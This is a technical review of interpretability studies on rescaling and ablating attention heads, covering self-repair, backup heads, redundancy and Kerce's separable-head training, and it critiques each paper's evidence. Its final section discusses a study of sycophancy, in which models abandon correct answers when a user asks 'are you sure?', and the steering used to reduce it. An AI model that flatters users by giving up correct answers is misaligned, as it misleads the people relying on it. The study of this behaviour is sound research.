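Part of the repair involves no other head or neuron. A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter, and the final normalisation then enlarges every remaining contribution. If S is the normalisation's divisor before the edit and S′ the divisor afterwards, and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

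(S/S′ − 1)·(original logit) + (S/S′)·(change in direct effect).

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 1.0 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −1.02, so the logit falls by 0.72 instead of 1.0. A 2% change in the divisor offsets more than a quarter of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they had to cap extreme values to get this figure and regard it as a rough indication.

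This repair is often smaller when measured on a logit difference, because normalisation multiplies the difference by the same 1.02 but the difference is often much smaller than the logit itself. If the difference is 4 and the head contributes 1.0 of it, the repair is 0.06 instead of 0.28. The repair also depends on the type of ablation. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, the residual stream became shorter on 91% of the selected tokens if they replaced the head's output with one from other text, and on all of them if they set it to zero.

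Some of the remaining repair comes from a few MLP neurons that oppose the head's direct effect. On more than 40% of the selected tokens in Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the final MLP block offset at least 10% of that effect. These neurons vary with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

### Opposition in the unedited model

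Ahmad and colleagues argue that most compensation comes from counterweights, so it is already present before anyone edits the model and an ablation only reveals it. On a name-completion task, they found seven heads whose response varied with the size of the edit as their account predicts, and all seven were counterweights.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found similar opposition between neighbouring layers in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. They compared the directions of the layers' contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. It averaged about −0.2 between neighbouring layers and reached −0.4 in some cases. The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. Layers further apart did not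 oppose each other on average.

To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied the earlier layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 and fed the result to the next layer. As the factor rose, the cosine similarity between the two layers' contributions fell almost linearly, meaning that the next layer opposed the earlier one more strongly. At a factor of 0, the similarity became positive in some early layers, so the next layer supplied part of the missing contribution. Above a factor of 2, the opposition began to weaken.

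This is direct evidence that compensation can change gradually with a scaling factor, in both directions. But cosine similarity measures an angle, so the near-linear change doesn't show what share of the edit remains after compensation. Patrawala and colleagues rescaled whole layers, and they didn't measure the effect on the model's answers.

Their analysis of Llama 3.1 8B suggests that how much of a change survives depends on what the earlier layer writes. They calculated how the next layer responds to a small change along each direction of the residual stream. For the directions in which the earlier layer wrote most strongly, the responses clustered around −1, which cancels the change completely, and 0.5, which increases it by half. An overall repair of 70% could therefore be an average of some signals that vanish and others that grow.

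### Holding the backup heads still

GPT-2 lacks this opposition between neighbouring layers, but it does have backup heads, whose effect grows when the main heads are removed. Researchers have studied them with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is Mary. In GPT-2 small, three main heads copy the right name, and earlier work identified eight backups among the other 141 heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests two ways of ranking heads to find these eight. When heads are ranked by the effect of removing each one alone, a backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup 60% of the time, hardly better than chance. When they are ranked by how much that effect grows once the three main heads are gone, the figure is 94%. Search methods that edit one head at a time can therefore miss heads that determine how well an edit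 works.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured what such heads do in six Pythia models. They removed heads that retrieve the right name and divided the compensation into three parts. Suppression heads, which normally lower the right name's logit, may lower it less. All other heads and MLP blocks may change their contributions, which is the backup response. The final normalisation accounts for the rest. The loss in the logit difference between the two names is then

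loss = contribution removed − weaker suppression − backup response − change from normalisation.

To compare models fairly, they aimed to remove a contribution of about 0.8 logits from each. Where removing whole heads missed the target, they scaled down the output of the last head instead. They then repeated the edit while holding the main backup heads at their outputs from the unedited model, so that those heads could not respond. In a further condition, they also held the suppression heads. The table gives each loss as a percentage of the contribution that the edit removed in that condition. A negative loss means the model favoured the right name more strongly after the edit.

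| Pythia model | All heads free to respond | Backup heads held | Backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | −8% | 10% | 91% |
| 1B | −28% | −16% | 103% |
| 1.4B | −4% | 50% | 66% |
| 2.8B | 54% | 148% | 199% |
| 6.9B | 68% | 81% | 109% |
| 12B | 68% | 103% | 120% |

Compensation more than cancelled the damage in the three smaller models, but in the three larger ones the logit difference still fell by 54% to 68% of the removed contribution. Part of the reason is that suppression heads normally lower the logit difference more in the smaller models, by about 1.1 at 410M compared with 0.2 at 12B, so more is regained when they suppress less.

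Holding the backup heads increased the loss in every model, so their response helps preserve the answer. But the increase doesn't measure their contribution alone, because other components can respond when these heads are held. In the 1B model, the heads outside the removed and suppression groups had a net response of 1.106 logits, but holding the one selected backup head raised the loss by only 0.101. The suppression heads probably compensated, since holding them as well brought the loss slightly above the full contribution removed. In the 2.8B model, holding the backup heads raised the loss well above the contribution removed, which suggests that later components also depend on these heads' adjustments.

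Compensation also occurs when heads are only weakened. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54, almost the same proportion as in the example with 1.0 and 0.3. Scaling factors between 0 and 1 are therefore likely to trigger compensation too. It is less certain that the trend with size holds than that compensation occurs, because the evidence for the trend comes mainly from one task and one model family, although some measurements showed a similar trend in OPT, another family.

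### A function spread over many heads

Even without repair, changing a small group of heads may have a limited effect because many others do the same job. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* tests this on copying in GPT-2 small. The input is 128 random tokens followed by an exact repetition, and the paper measures how much better the model predicts the second copy than the first. Replacing the outputs of the five heads best known for such copying with their average values removed 60.8% of this advantage. Doing the same to a group of 30 heads that includes those five removed 94.7%. For random groups with the same number of heads in each layer, the median was 1.9%.

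The 30 heads were grouped because their weights write to and read from similar directions in the residual stream, so the selection did not depend on the copying test. The paper attributes the extra 34 points to redundancy, since the other members do little when removed alone. Backup heads would produce the same result, and the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right because it does not compare the other heads' outputs before and after the five are removed.

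Larger models may spread a function across more components. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) examined how a model's answer to one yes/no question, such as whether chess is a sport, affects its answer to another question about chess. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured how far this shifted the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question, using 3,600 pairs of questions and 22 models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters.

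For each model, Armstrong used gradients to rank the attention heads on half of the subjects. On the other half, he copied the outputs of the top ten heads from the conversation with "Yes" into the one with "No". A share of 1 means that the copied outputs reproduce the whole shift. The share was 1.06 to 1.44 in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, 0.41 to 0.79 in those with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 0.28 and 0.40 in the two with 70 to 73 billion. Ten random heads gave shares between −0.01 and 0.10. Shares can exceed 1 because the remaining heads in those models push the other way, again offsetting part of the top heads' effect.

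Training also affects how concentrated a function is. The share fell from 1.06 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to 0.41 in the instruction-tuned version, from 1.24 to 0.52 in Mistral-7B, and from 1.34 to 0.69 in Qwen3-4B. However, a later instruction-tuned release of Qwen3-4B had a share of 1.24. Kerce has tried to use training to reduce compensation. The fall with size may partly reflect the method, because ten heads are a smaller fraction of a large model and the gradients used for the ranking may be less accurate there.

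The results from Armstrong and from Gupta and colleagues have opposite implications for rescaling in large models. If a function is spread over more heads, ten of them contribute a smaller part of it, but if compensation is weaker, more of their contribution reaches the output. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't show which effect is stronger for any one behaviour.

### The same heads on a different task

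A head's response curve also depends on the model's task. In six models, Armstrong repeated the head ranking after changing only the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One version asked the model to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, the other as a helpful assistant. In five models, the ten heads chosen under the survey prompt still carried 0.52 to 0.88 of the effect under the assistant prompt.

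In the sixth, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, they carried −0.70. The first answer pulled the second in the same direction for 12% of question pairs under the survey prompt and 81% under the assistant prompt. Changing the instructions might therefore reverse even the direction of an edit's effect in this model, which is usually the easiest thing to predict.

A change of task can alter the effect of editing a head, either because the head writes something different or because later components respond differently to the same output. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, found both. Their prompts stated whether each of three links in a small network existed and asked about one of them. To change the task without changing the prompt, they subtracted the average activation when the prompt asks about the first link from the average when it asks about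 the second, and added the resulting vector to the residual stream in an early layer. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, this switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions have opposite answers. Two chosen heads that had been sensitive mainly to the first link became sensitive mainly to the second.

Mohapatra and Bassett then tested how well the earlier head's output predicts the response of the later one. They shifted the earlier head's output along two directions and recorded the resulting changes in the later head. If a₁ and a₂ are the changes in the earlier head and b₁ and b₂ those in the later one, the response map is

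M = ½·(b₁a₁ᵀ/‖a₁‖² + b₂a₂ᵀ/‖a₂‖²).

Multiplying the map M by a new change in the earlier head gives a linear forecast for the later head. One map was built before the task switched and another after. Both were used to forecast the effect of replacing the earlier head's output with what it would have been if one link had been different. Compared with the average of the two maps, the map for the current task reduced the mean squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen.

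The task therefore made a large difference to the forecast in one model and a small one in the other. The maps came from edits on the same prompt as the forecast, so the experiment doesn't show whether a map would work on a new prompt. The forecasts also predicted only a head's output, not the answer. Restoring either head's output from before the switch reversed at most 1.6% of the change in the answer, perhaps because many other heads had switched too.

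Mohapatra and Bassett made the same change to the earlier head in two contexts, using versions of the two models fine-tuned on such tasks. The models had to say whether two links both existed. If the second link is absent, the answer is no regardless of the first, so information about the first matters only when the second is present. The later head's mean squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen when that information mattered as when it did not. Since the change was the same in both contexts, the difference must come from how the rest of the model responded.

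Tests on a single task can also miss some of what a head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that Anthropic built to examine attention heads on broad collections of text. They used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, including a head that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. On broad text, this head also connects the pieces of long words that the tokenizer has split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of years such as 1776. Rescaling the head to change how the model breaks lines could therefore affect words and dates too, and a test that used only line-breaking prompts would miss those side effects.

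Another head, which had appeared to select the answer in multiple-choice questions, seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copy it, for example when classifying the sentiment of a text or following a dialogue between two speakers. None of the broad-text examples on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general function, but they lack a description of it precise enough to test. They examined only a few heads and did not rescale any of them, so how far the side effects of an edit would spread is still unknown.

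## A model trained for separable heads, and its control model

When other components compensate for an edit, or many heads share a job, the effect of rescaling one head is a poor measure of what that head contributes. Kerce, at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, tried to train a model whose heads do separate jobs, so that rescaling a few of them would strongly change one behaviour without affecting others. Kerce also trained a control model without one part of the training objective. Scaling two heads from 0 to 1.5 changed capitalisation smoothly and monotonically in the first model, and capitalisation varied over a range about 4.3 times as wide as in the control.

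### The two streams and the gates

Both models are small. Each has six layers of six heads, 36 heads in all, and a residual stream of 384 numbers. Kerce trained them on grade-school teaching texts.

The design divides the residual stream x into two parts that add up to the whole:

x = x_t + x_e.

The token stream x_t starts as the token's own vector, and the context stream x_e starts at zero. In both models the token stream stays frozen, so the attention heads and MLP blocks write only to x_e. Kerce argues that the token part of the stream in ordinary models can contain hidden backup copies of a computation, and that freezing the token stream prevents this.

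The published equations don't support that argument. In them, the heads and MLP blocks read the sum x_t + x_e, and after each layer the sum becomes

x_t + x_e + attention output + MLP output.

An ordinary residual stream follows the same rule, because it too is the original token vector plus everything added since. Keeping the two parts separate therefore doesn't change the computation. It would if the heads computed their value vectors from x_t alone, as they do in two related designs described below. Kerce's code may work that way, but the equations compute the values from the sum. In either case, the supervised and control models share the architecture, so the split can't explain a difference between them.

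Each head also has a learned gate, which multiplies its output before the output matrix:

y = g ⊙ (A·V).

Here A·V is the head's usual mix of value vectors and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The gate g is a list of 64 numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes separately at each position. The gate already scales the head's output, and a researcher's factor multiplies the result. If a gate value is 0.5, a factor of 1.5 gives 0.75 of the ungated output, which the head could also have produced with a gate value of 0.75. If the gate value is 0.9, the same factor gives 1.35 of the ungated output, which is more than the head could have produced in training. The same edit can therefore keep the output within its natural range at one token and push it outside that range at the next.

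### An extra prediction at every layer

In ordinary training, only the prediction after the last layer counts. Per-layer supervision also requires a prediction after each earlier layer. The model normalises the stream at that point and converts it to logits with the same matrix that it uses at the end. If L₀ to L₅ are the losses after layers 0 to 5, training minimises

L₅ + 0.1·(⅙L₀ + 2⁄6 L₁ + 3⁄6 L₂ + 4⁄6 L₃ + ⅚L₄).

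Each loss is minus the log-probability of the actual next token. Suppose the losses after the six layers are 6, 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5 and 3. The weighted sum of the first five is 10.5, so the total is 3 + 0.1·10.5 = 4.05, of which the extra predictions contribute 1.05. Later layers have more weight, and the five extra losses together have a quarter of the weight of the final one.

Kerce expects a loss at every layer to separate the heads because of gradient starvation, in which the features a network learns first reduce the loss so much that little gradient remains for learning others. On this account, gradient starvation leads later layers to develop backups instead of distinct functions, and the added losses force each layer to make its own progress. But the added losses could instead make later heads redundant, because all six predictions have the same target and an early layer may already predict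 the right token.

The control model was trained the same way but without the extra losses. Both models use dropout, which was once suspected of causing backup behaviour, so dropout can't explain a difference between them.

The extra losses did change where predictions form. For 10,000 predictions in each model, Kerce found the earliest layer after which the top-ranked token no longer changed. In the supervised model, 26% of predictions had settled by the second layer, compared with 5% in the control. A loss that rewards early predictions would be expected to have this effect, and a model could reduce that loss without dividing its work neatly among heads.

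### Scaling and removing the entity heads

Kerce chose the heads by studying attention patterns in the last layer, layer 5. Heads 4 and 5, which Kerce calls entity heads, attend to mentions of people and things. Heads 2 and 3, the anchor heads, attend to words that mark syntax. The first of the three tasks has 8 capitalisation cases, in which the model has to repeat a word in the form established by the text. The second has 16 gender cases, in which it has to match a pronoun to someone of the right gender. The third has 50 Winograd cases, in which it has to resolve ambiguous pronouns using general knowledge.

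For the scaling experiment, Kerce plotted a "capitalization ratio", which the paper doesn't define, against the factor applied to the entity heads. The ratio's axis runs from 0.80 to 1.00, so the ratio varies by at most about 0.20 in the supervised model and at most about 0.05 in the control.

It is also unclear where the factor acts, because Kerce describes the edit as scaling the heads' "attention". Multiplying the attention weights after the softmax is the same as multiplying the head's output, so a factor of 0 removes the head. If the factor instead multiplies the scores before the softmax, a factor of 0 makes the head attend equally to every visible token, and a higher factor concentrates its attention on fewer tokens.

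If the factor multiplies the output, a smooth, monotonic curve is unsurprising in either model. Only one MLP block and the final normalisation come after these heads, so the logits should respond almost linearly over a range as short as 0 to 1.5. The width of the range is more informative than the shape of the curve.

The paper also describes the effects as predictable. Kerce computed 163 features for each prediction, such as its probability after each layer and each head's strongest attention weight, and states that these features predict which tokens will be sensitive to ablation. The paper doesn't report a comparison of predicted and measured sensitivity. It does show that clustering the raw activations mostly sorts predictions by type of word, while grouping them by the features gives almost entirely different groups. The features therefore contain information other than word type, but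 this doesn't show that they predict sensitivity to ablation.

Kerce then removed the heads completely by setting their outputs to zero. The table gives the reported change in the probability of the correct answer. A negative figure means the heads had been raising that probability.

| Task | Cases | Heads removed | Supervised model | Control model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | Entity | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
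| Gender | 16 | Anchor | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Winograd | 50 | Entity | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

The text describes the first result as an 11.4 percent fall in accuracy. With eight cases, accuracy can change only in steps of 12.5 percentage points, so the number must refer to a probability or to the capitalisation ratio.

A heatmap in the same paper gives a second set of figures, including the effect of each pair of heads on the other tasks.

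| Heads removed | Model | Capitalisation | Gender | Winograd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Supervised | −2.7% | −0.2% | +1.1% |
| Entity | Control | −0.7% | −3.3% | +0.0% |
| Anchor | Supervised | none printed | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| Anchor | Control | none printed | −0.3% | +0.3% |

The gender and Winograd figures agree with the first table, but the capitalisation effects are much smaller, at −2.7% instead of −11.4% for the supervised model and −0.7% instead of −2.1% for the control. Kerce doesn't explain the difference, but it might come from using two different measures. The supervised model responds more strongly in both sets of figures, by a factor of 5.4 in the first table and 3.9 here, which somewhat supports the direction of the result but not its size. The paper gives no spread or interval for the capitalisation cases, and with only eight of them, one unusual case could change the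 average considerably.

Kerce concludes from the heatmap that the supervised model separates the two functions cleanly, with entity heads serving capitalisation and anchor heads serving gender. The entity row fits this conclusion, but the anchor row lacks the value that would show whether the anchor heads also affect capitalisation.

### The Winograd averages and their spread

The 23-fold ratio is the most striking number in the paper, but it has the weakest support. The 95% confidence interval for the average Winograd effect runs from −0.38 to 3.12 percentage points in the supervised model and from −0.12 to 0.23 in the control. Both intervals include zero, so the data don't establish that removing the heads changes the average in either model, and a ratio of two such averages means very little. Kerce also interprets the positive average in the supervised model as a sign that the entity heads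 interfere with reasoning, but the interval doesn't support that interpretation.

The effect of removing the heads varies more between cases in the supervised model, where the standard deviation is 6.32 points, than in the control, where it is 0.63. An average near zero can result from large rises and falls that cancel out, and Kerce takes the wider spread as the main evidence that supervision exposes which predictions depend on the heads. Removing heads that no prediction relied on could not produce this spread.

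However, a few cases may account for much of that spread. The axis on the plot of individual cases reaches +30 points, and the supervised model's interval extends further above its average than below it, which suggests some large positive changes. A single case at +30 would account for about two fifths of the variance.

The spread also depends on how likely the correct answers were before the edit. Suppose removing the heads raises the correct token's log-odds by 0.5 in both models. A token that starts at a probability of 50% would gain 12 percentage points, but one that starts at 1% would gain only 0.6. The spreads could therefore differ by a factor of nearly twenty even if the heads had identical effects on the log-odds. Small models trained on school texts may well give low probabilities to the correct answers to Winograd questions. Kerce does not report either model's starting probabilities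 or validation loss. The validation losses would show whether the two models predict text equally well. Reporting logit differences would largely remove this weakness, which also affects the capitalisation results.

### The same head numbers in two models

Kerce edited heads with the same numbers in both models and doesn't describe searching for the corresponding heads in the control. Head numbers don't correspond between separately trained models, so heads 4 and 5 may have different functions in the control.

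This seems to matter here, because removing the "entity" heads in the control lowers its gender score by 3.3%, the largest effect in the heatmap. The control does respond to the edit, but on another task. Kerce takes this as evidence of entanglement, meaning that tasks in the control share heads. But these two heads could equally do the gender task in the control while others handle capitalisation. If we instead compare the pair with the larger reported effect on gender in each model, the score falls by 2.0% in the supervised model and 3.3% in the control. The ratio then drops from 6.7 to 0.6, making the control the more sensitive model.

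Matching heads by position can be very misleading. In a related paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, Kerce and Fox (2026) measured how often each head attends most strongly to the person or thing that a pronoun refers to. The best head in their new model did so in 48.3% of cases, compared with 6.9% for the head at the same position in a standard model. But the standard model's own best head, three layers earlier, reached 46.9%.

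Two models with the same training objective can still use different heads for the same function. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, changing only the random seed, on simple stories and a task that required retrieving a code word from earlier in the text. All six models learned the task, but each used different heads. In one of them, removing four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four other randomly chosen heads from the same layer had no effect. Comparing those four positions in one run with the same positions in another could easily give a large ratio, even though the training objective was the same.

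Kerce reports only one training run for each objective, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra losses from ordinary variation between runs. The two models may have started from the same random weights, which would make their heads more likely to correspond, but the paper doesn't say whether they did.

The paper also has no random-head control. Xu used one that would suit this design, removing an equal number of other heads from the same layers. Testing every pair of heads in Kerce's models would take little compute, since each model has only 15 pairs in the last layer and 630 overall. Doing this in both models would show whether supervision concentrates capitalisation in fewer heads or puts it in different ones.

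### Why the last layer is an awkward place to test repair

Kerce attributes the control's weak response to the Hydra effect. The edited heads are in the last of six layers, so no later heads can compensate for the edit. Only the MLP block in the same layer and the final normalisation could do so, and both offset part of an edit in the models that Rushing and Nanda studied.

Removing a head from the control may have a small effect for two simpler reasons than repair. Other heads may already supply the same information, or the removed head may never have contributed much to the task. Kerce reports only the total effect of removing each head, and comparing this with the head's direct contribution to the correct logit would help to decide between the explanations. If the direct contributions were similar in the two models and only the total effects differed, repair would be the likely cause.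 If the control's heads contributed less in the first place, that could explain the small effect without repair.

The position of the heads also complicates the case for per-layer supervision. The extra losses apply to the predictions after layers 0 to 4, which a head in layer 5 can't influence, so they provide no gradient for that head's own weights. They can change the head only indirectly, by altering the stream that reaches it and the token vectors that all layers share. A last-layer head may well specialise when the earlier layers deliver something different, but the direct pressure on each layer, which is central to Kerce's argument, did not act on the heads in the experiment. Heads in earlier layers would have been a better test, because they receive the extra gradient and at least one later layer could compensate for an edit to them.

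### The stated limits and what the comparison supports

Kerce lists four limits. The results come from one unusual family of architectures, which includes even the control model. The models have only six layers, and larger ones may compensate in ways that the extra losses don't prevent. The training text was simple and uniform. Kerce also doesn't compare the method with sparse autoencoders, which are widely used to break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. Kerce doesn't claim that the method would work in models with billions of parameters, and notes that redundancy may make a model more robust, so separable heads would give up some of that robustness.

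The first limit may be less serious than it appears. If the published equations are right, the control is computationally an ordinary transformer with added gates, so the comparison also gives some evidence about ordinary training.

The strength of the experiment is its control model, which differs in a single term of the training objective. Few studies of rescaling have a comparable control, since most edit a model that someone else trained for another purpose. However, the experiment supports a conclusion only about these two networks. Rescaling or removing heads 4 and 5 of the last layer changed capitalisation about four to five times as much in the network with extra losses as in the control. Attributing this difference to the losses would require several training runs of each kind, with the heads chosen by the same procedure in every run and tested on other cases.

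### The two-stream design without the extra losses

The architecture comes from *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), which includes per-layer supervision only as an optional extension. In the standard version, attention heads write to the token stream and MLP blocks write to the context stream. The heads compute their value vectors from the token stream alone. When that stream is frozen, a head can pass on only information from the original token vectors, although the whole stream still determines where it attends. These restrictions make the model somewhat less accurate. The validation loss was 2.58 with a single stream, 2.67 with two and 2.66 with the token stream frozen.

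Kerce and Fox tested what each stream carries by removing it, which amounts to scaling the whole stream by 0. Removing the token stream raised the loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%. Replacing the token stream with the vectors of random words raised the loss by 28%.

They also tested a graded edit, multiplying every head's attention scores by a factor α before the softmax. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4, α = 2 changes these to 0.69 and 0.31, and α = 16 gives the first token more than 0.99. The weights still sum to 1, so the edit makes the head more selective without multiplying its output as ordinary rescaling does. The table gives the validation loss for four versions with a frozen token stream, which differ in how freely the heads can mix their information or in whether gates are present.

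| Version | α = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted mixing | 1.80 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| One mixing weight per pair of heads | 1.84 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| No mixing between heads | 1.87 | 1.96 | 2.12 | 2.28 | 2.38 |
| Unrestricted mixing, with gates | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.15 | 2.30 | 2.39 |

All four curves rise steadily, including the one for unrestricted mixing, so an orderly response doesn't require isolated heads. The gates didn't make the model more tolerant of the edit. In every version the last doubling adds less than the one before, probably because attention already gives nearly all the weight to a single token.

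Kerce and Fox report these increases as 16% to 27% and conclude that the models have learned discrete algorithms, which select tokens instead of blending them. The percentages understate the damage. Loss is logarithmic, so a rise of 0.30 to 0.51 means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by 26% to 40%. The conclusion also goes beyond the evidence, because they report that attention at α = 1 typically covers only two or three tokens, so even extreme sharpening discards just one or two.

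### Rescaling in the late-fusion model

The late-fusion model of Kerce and Fox freezes the token stream and prevents the heads from mixing their information. The token stream is combined with the model's other stream only when the model computes the logits. A standard transformer trained on the same children's stories had a validation loss of 1.811. Freezing the token stream alone raised the loss to 1.840, and also preventing the heads from mixing raised it to 1.906. The most restricted model, which also limited mixing in the MLP blocks, had a loss of 2.102.

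Kerce and Fox examined recency heads, whose attention to a word depends on whether the word comes first or last. The prompts were sentences such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", where the pronoun more plausibly refers to the key. In each model, they multiplied the outputs of the recency heads by 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. They measured the effect as the pronoun's attention to the tool (here, the key) minus its attention to the container (the box), averaged over 58 prompts.

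When the researchers scaled one or three heads, the late-fusion model's score changed gradually and almost linearly, while the standard transformer's dropped steeply, even at a factor of 0.75. Removing only the most position-dependent head raised the late-fusion model's score by about 0.002 and lowered the standard transformer's by about 0.008. This comparison is fairer in two ways than the one between the supervised model and its control, because the researchers looked for the heads separately in each model and scaled the same number in each.

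Editing truly separable heads should cause a large change in the behaviour they serve and only a small change elsewhere. The capitalisation experiment measured the intended effect of an edit, but this one measures a side effect, so a small response counts as success here. Kerce and Fox report the side effect on preference for the tool, but not how much the edit reduced the preference for recent words. If that reduction was also small, the small side effect is weaker evidence that the heads are separable.

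For the removal of all recency heads, they report Cohen's d, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation. It was −0.158 in the late-fusion model (seven heads removed), −0.298 in the standard model (three) and −0.672 in the most restricted model (five). They describe the damage to the late-fusion model as minimal, but its preference for the tool fell by 86%, from 0.0058 to 0.0008, while the most restricted model's fell by 66%, from 0.0201 to 0.0068. The late-fusion model's d is small partly because its preference was small to begin with, and partly because its scores vary more between prompts. The scores also measure attention, so they don't show whether the model's predictions changed.

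The published head scores raise further doubt about whether position and meaning are separated. Head 3 in layer 4 is the late-fusion model's best head for resolving pronouns, and Kerce and Fox present it as a specialist that tracks meaning regardless of position. Yet its position score is 0.23, the second highest in the model and three times their threshold for a recency head. In the standard transformer, the best head for resolving pronouns is also the most position-dependent. Removing the recency heads therefore removed the best pronoun head in both models.

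### Streams and supervision varied separately

The capitalisation experiment varied only the extra losses, so it can't show what the two streams contribute. A later study, *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* (Kerce, 2026), varied both by comparing four kinds of model, with or without separate streams and with or without per-layer supervision. The models matched in vocabulary and number of parameters.

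The study measured how many directions in the residual stream can influence the prediction at a given layer. Let H be the covariance of the token vectors that convert the stream to logits, with each token weighted by its predicted probability. If someone adds a small vector δ to the stream, the average token vector changes by H·δ. When only two tokens A and B are possible, with vectors a and b and a probability p for A, this is

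H = p(1 − p)·(a − b)(a − b)ᵀ.

Only movement along a − b then has an effect, which is largest at p = 0.5 and vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1. With more candidate tokens, more directions matter, and the effective rank of H indicates roughly how many.

In ordinary single-stream models, Kerce found an effective rank of 8 at intermediate layers, out of 516 dimensions. Separating the streams raised it by up to 22, even without the extra losses. Per-layer supervision also raised it, but by less, whereas in the capitalisation paper supervision was the decisive factor. The increase in rank implies that separation did more than relabel the stream, since relabelling could not have changed H.

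The two papers measure different things, so their results need not conflict. A higher rank may also result from a model being less certain at an intermediate layer, rather than having more separable heads, because H has more directions when the predicted probability is spread over more tokens.

Kerce compared a concept's direction in the stream with the corresponding direction after accounting for H. The cosine similarity between the two predicted how well steering worked at each layer, with a threshold near 0.3, so it could help someone choose where to intervene. Where the similarity is low, pushing the stream towards the concept also shifts probability to unintended tokens. This result concerns steering along a direction in the stream, and it doesn't show whether separate streams would widen the range that rescaling a head can achieve.

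## Editing heads compared with editing elsewhere, and with prompting

Comparing two edits to the same model avoids having to match heads across separately trained models. But edits in different places have no common unit of strength. Nobody can say which steering strength in the residual stream equals a scaling factor of 2 on a head, or how strong a sentence in the system prompt is. Researchers can only compare how the edits change behaviour, and the comparison is informative only when the edits have similarly large side effects, since almost any edit will change a behaviour if it is strong enough.

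Comparisons also depend on how much each method was tuned. Someone who tries fifty combinations of heads and strengths but only one prompt gives head editing more chances to do well. A method that learns from many labelled examples also has an advantage over one that uses few or none.

Many experiments on steering with heads add a fixed vector to a head's output rather than multiplying it, so their results apply only indirectly to rescaling.

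### Sycophancy: adding a vector in three places

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* compares the effects of adding vectors to heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream. The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the user objects, for example by asking "are you sure?". The researchers tested Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions.

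At each site, they trained a linear probe, a logistic regression that tells from the activations whether the model gave in. The probe's weight vector w supplies the direction of the edit:

h + α·σ·w/‖w‖.

Here h is the activation and α is the steering strength. The paper doesn't define the scale σ, which is probably the spread of the activations along w. A negative α pushes the model away from giving in.

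For heads in Gemma-3, the researchers tried a grid of strengths and numbers of heads, starting with the heads whose probes were most accurate. As α became more negative, the sycophancy rate fell and the accuracy of the second answers generally rose, while the accuracy of the first answers stayed fairly stable. But when they edited single MLP blocks or the residual stream, the sycophancy rate did not change steadily with α, and the text often got worse. In Llama, adding the vector to one MLP block at a strength of −10 raised second-answer accuracy from 37.2% to 41.5%. Adding it to four blocks lowered second-answer accuracy to 36.0% and first-answer accuracy from 51.8% to 41.5%.

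The table compares the sites, with random directions and a system prompt as baselines. All figures are percentages.

| Edit | Gemma, sycophancy rate | Gemma, second answers correct | Llama, sycophancy rate | Llama, second answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 42.6 | 51.7 | 37.2 |
| Heads | 34.4 | 53.6 | 25.0 | 49.3 |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 39.0 |
| MLP | 43.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 39.8 |
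| MLP, random direction | 42.6 | 45.1 | 44.7 | 42.0 |
| Residual stream | 41.2 | 46.9 | 44.2 | 39.0 |
| System prompt | 40.7 | 48.1 | 37.5 | 48.2 |

In Llama, the MLP and residual-stream edits cut the sycophancy rate by about 7 points, but random vectors cut it by 7 to 9. The probe's direction clearly outperformed a random one only in the heads, where the margin was 11 points in Gemma and 18 in Llama.

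The accuracy of the probes did not predict this. In Gemma, the best probe reached 99.6% on the residual stream and 97.3% on the MLP blocks, so a signal can be easy to read in a place where it is still hard to change effectively. A note in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on interpretability, describes a similar problem with features (directions in a model's activations that researchers try to label with a meaning). It lists ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions, and in each group only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when multiplied by a negative number. One group, for a question about the colour of a sapphire, had three features that all looked as if they could stand for blue.

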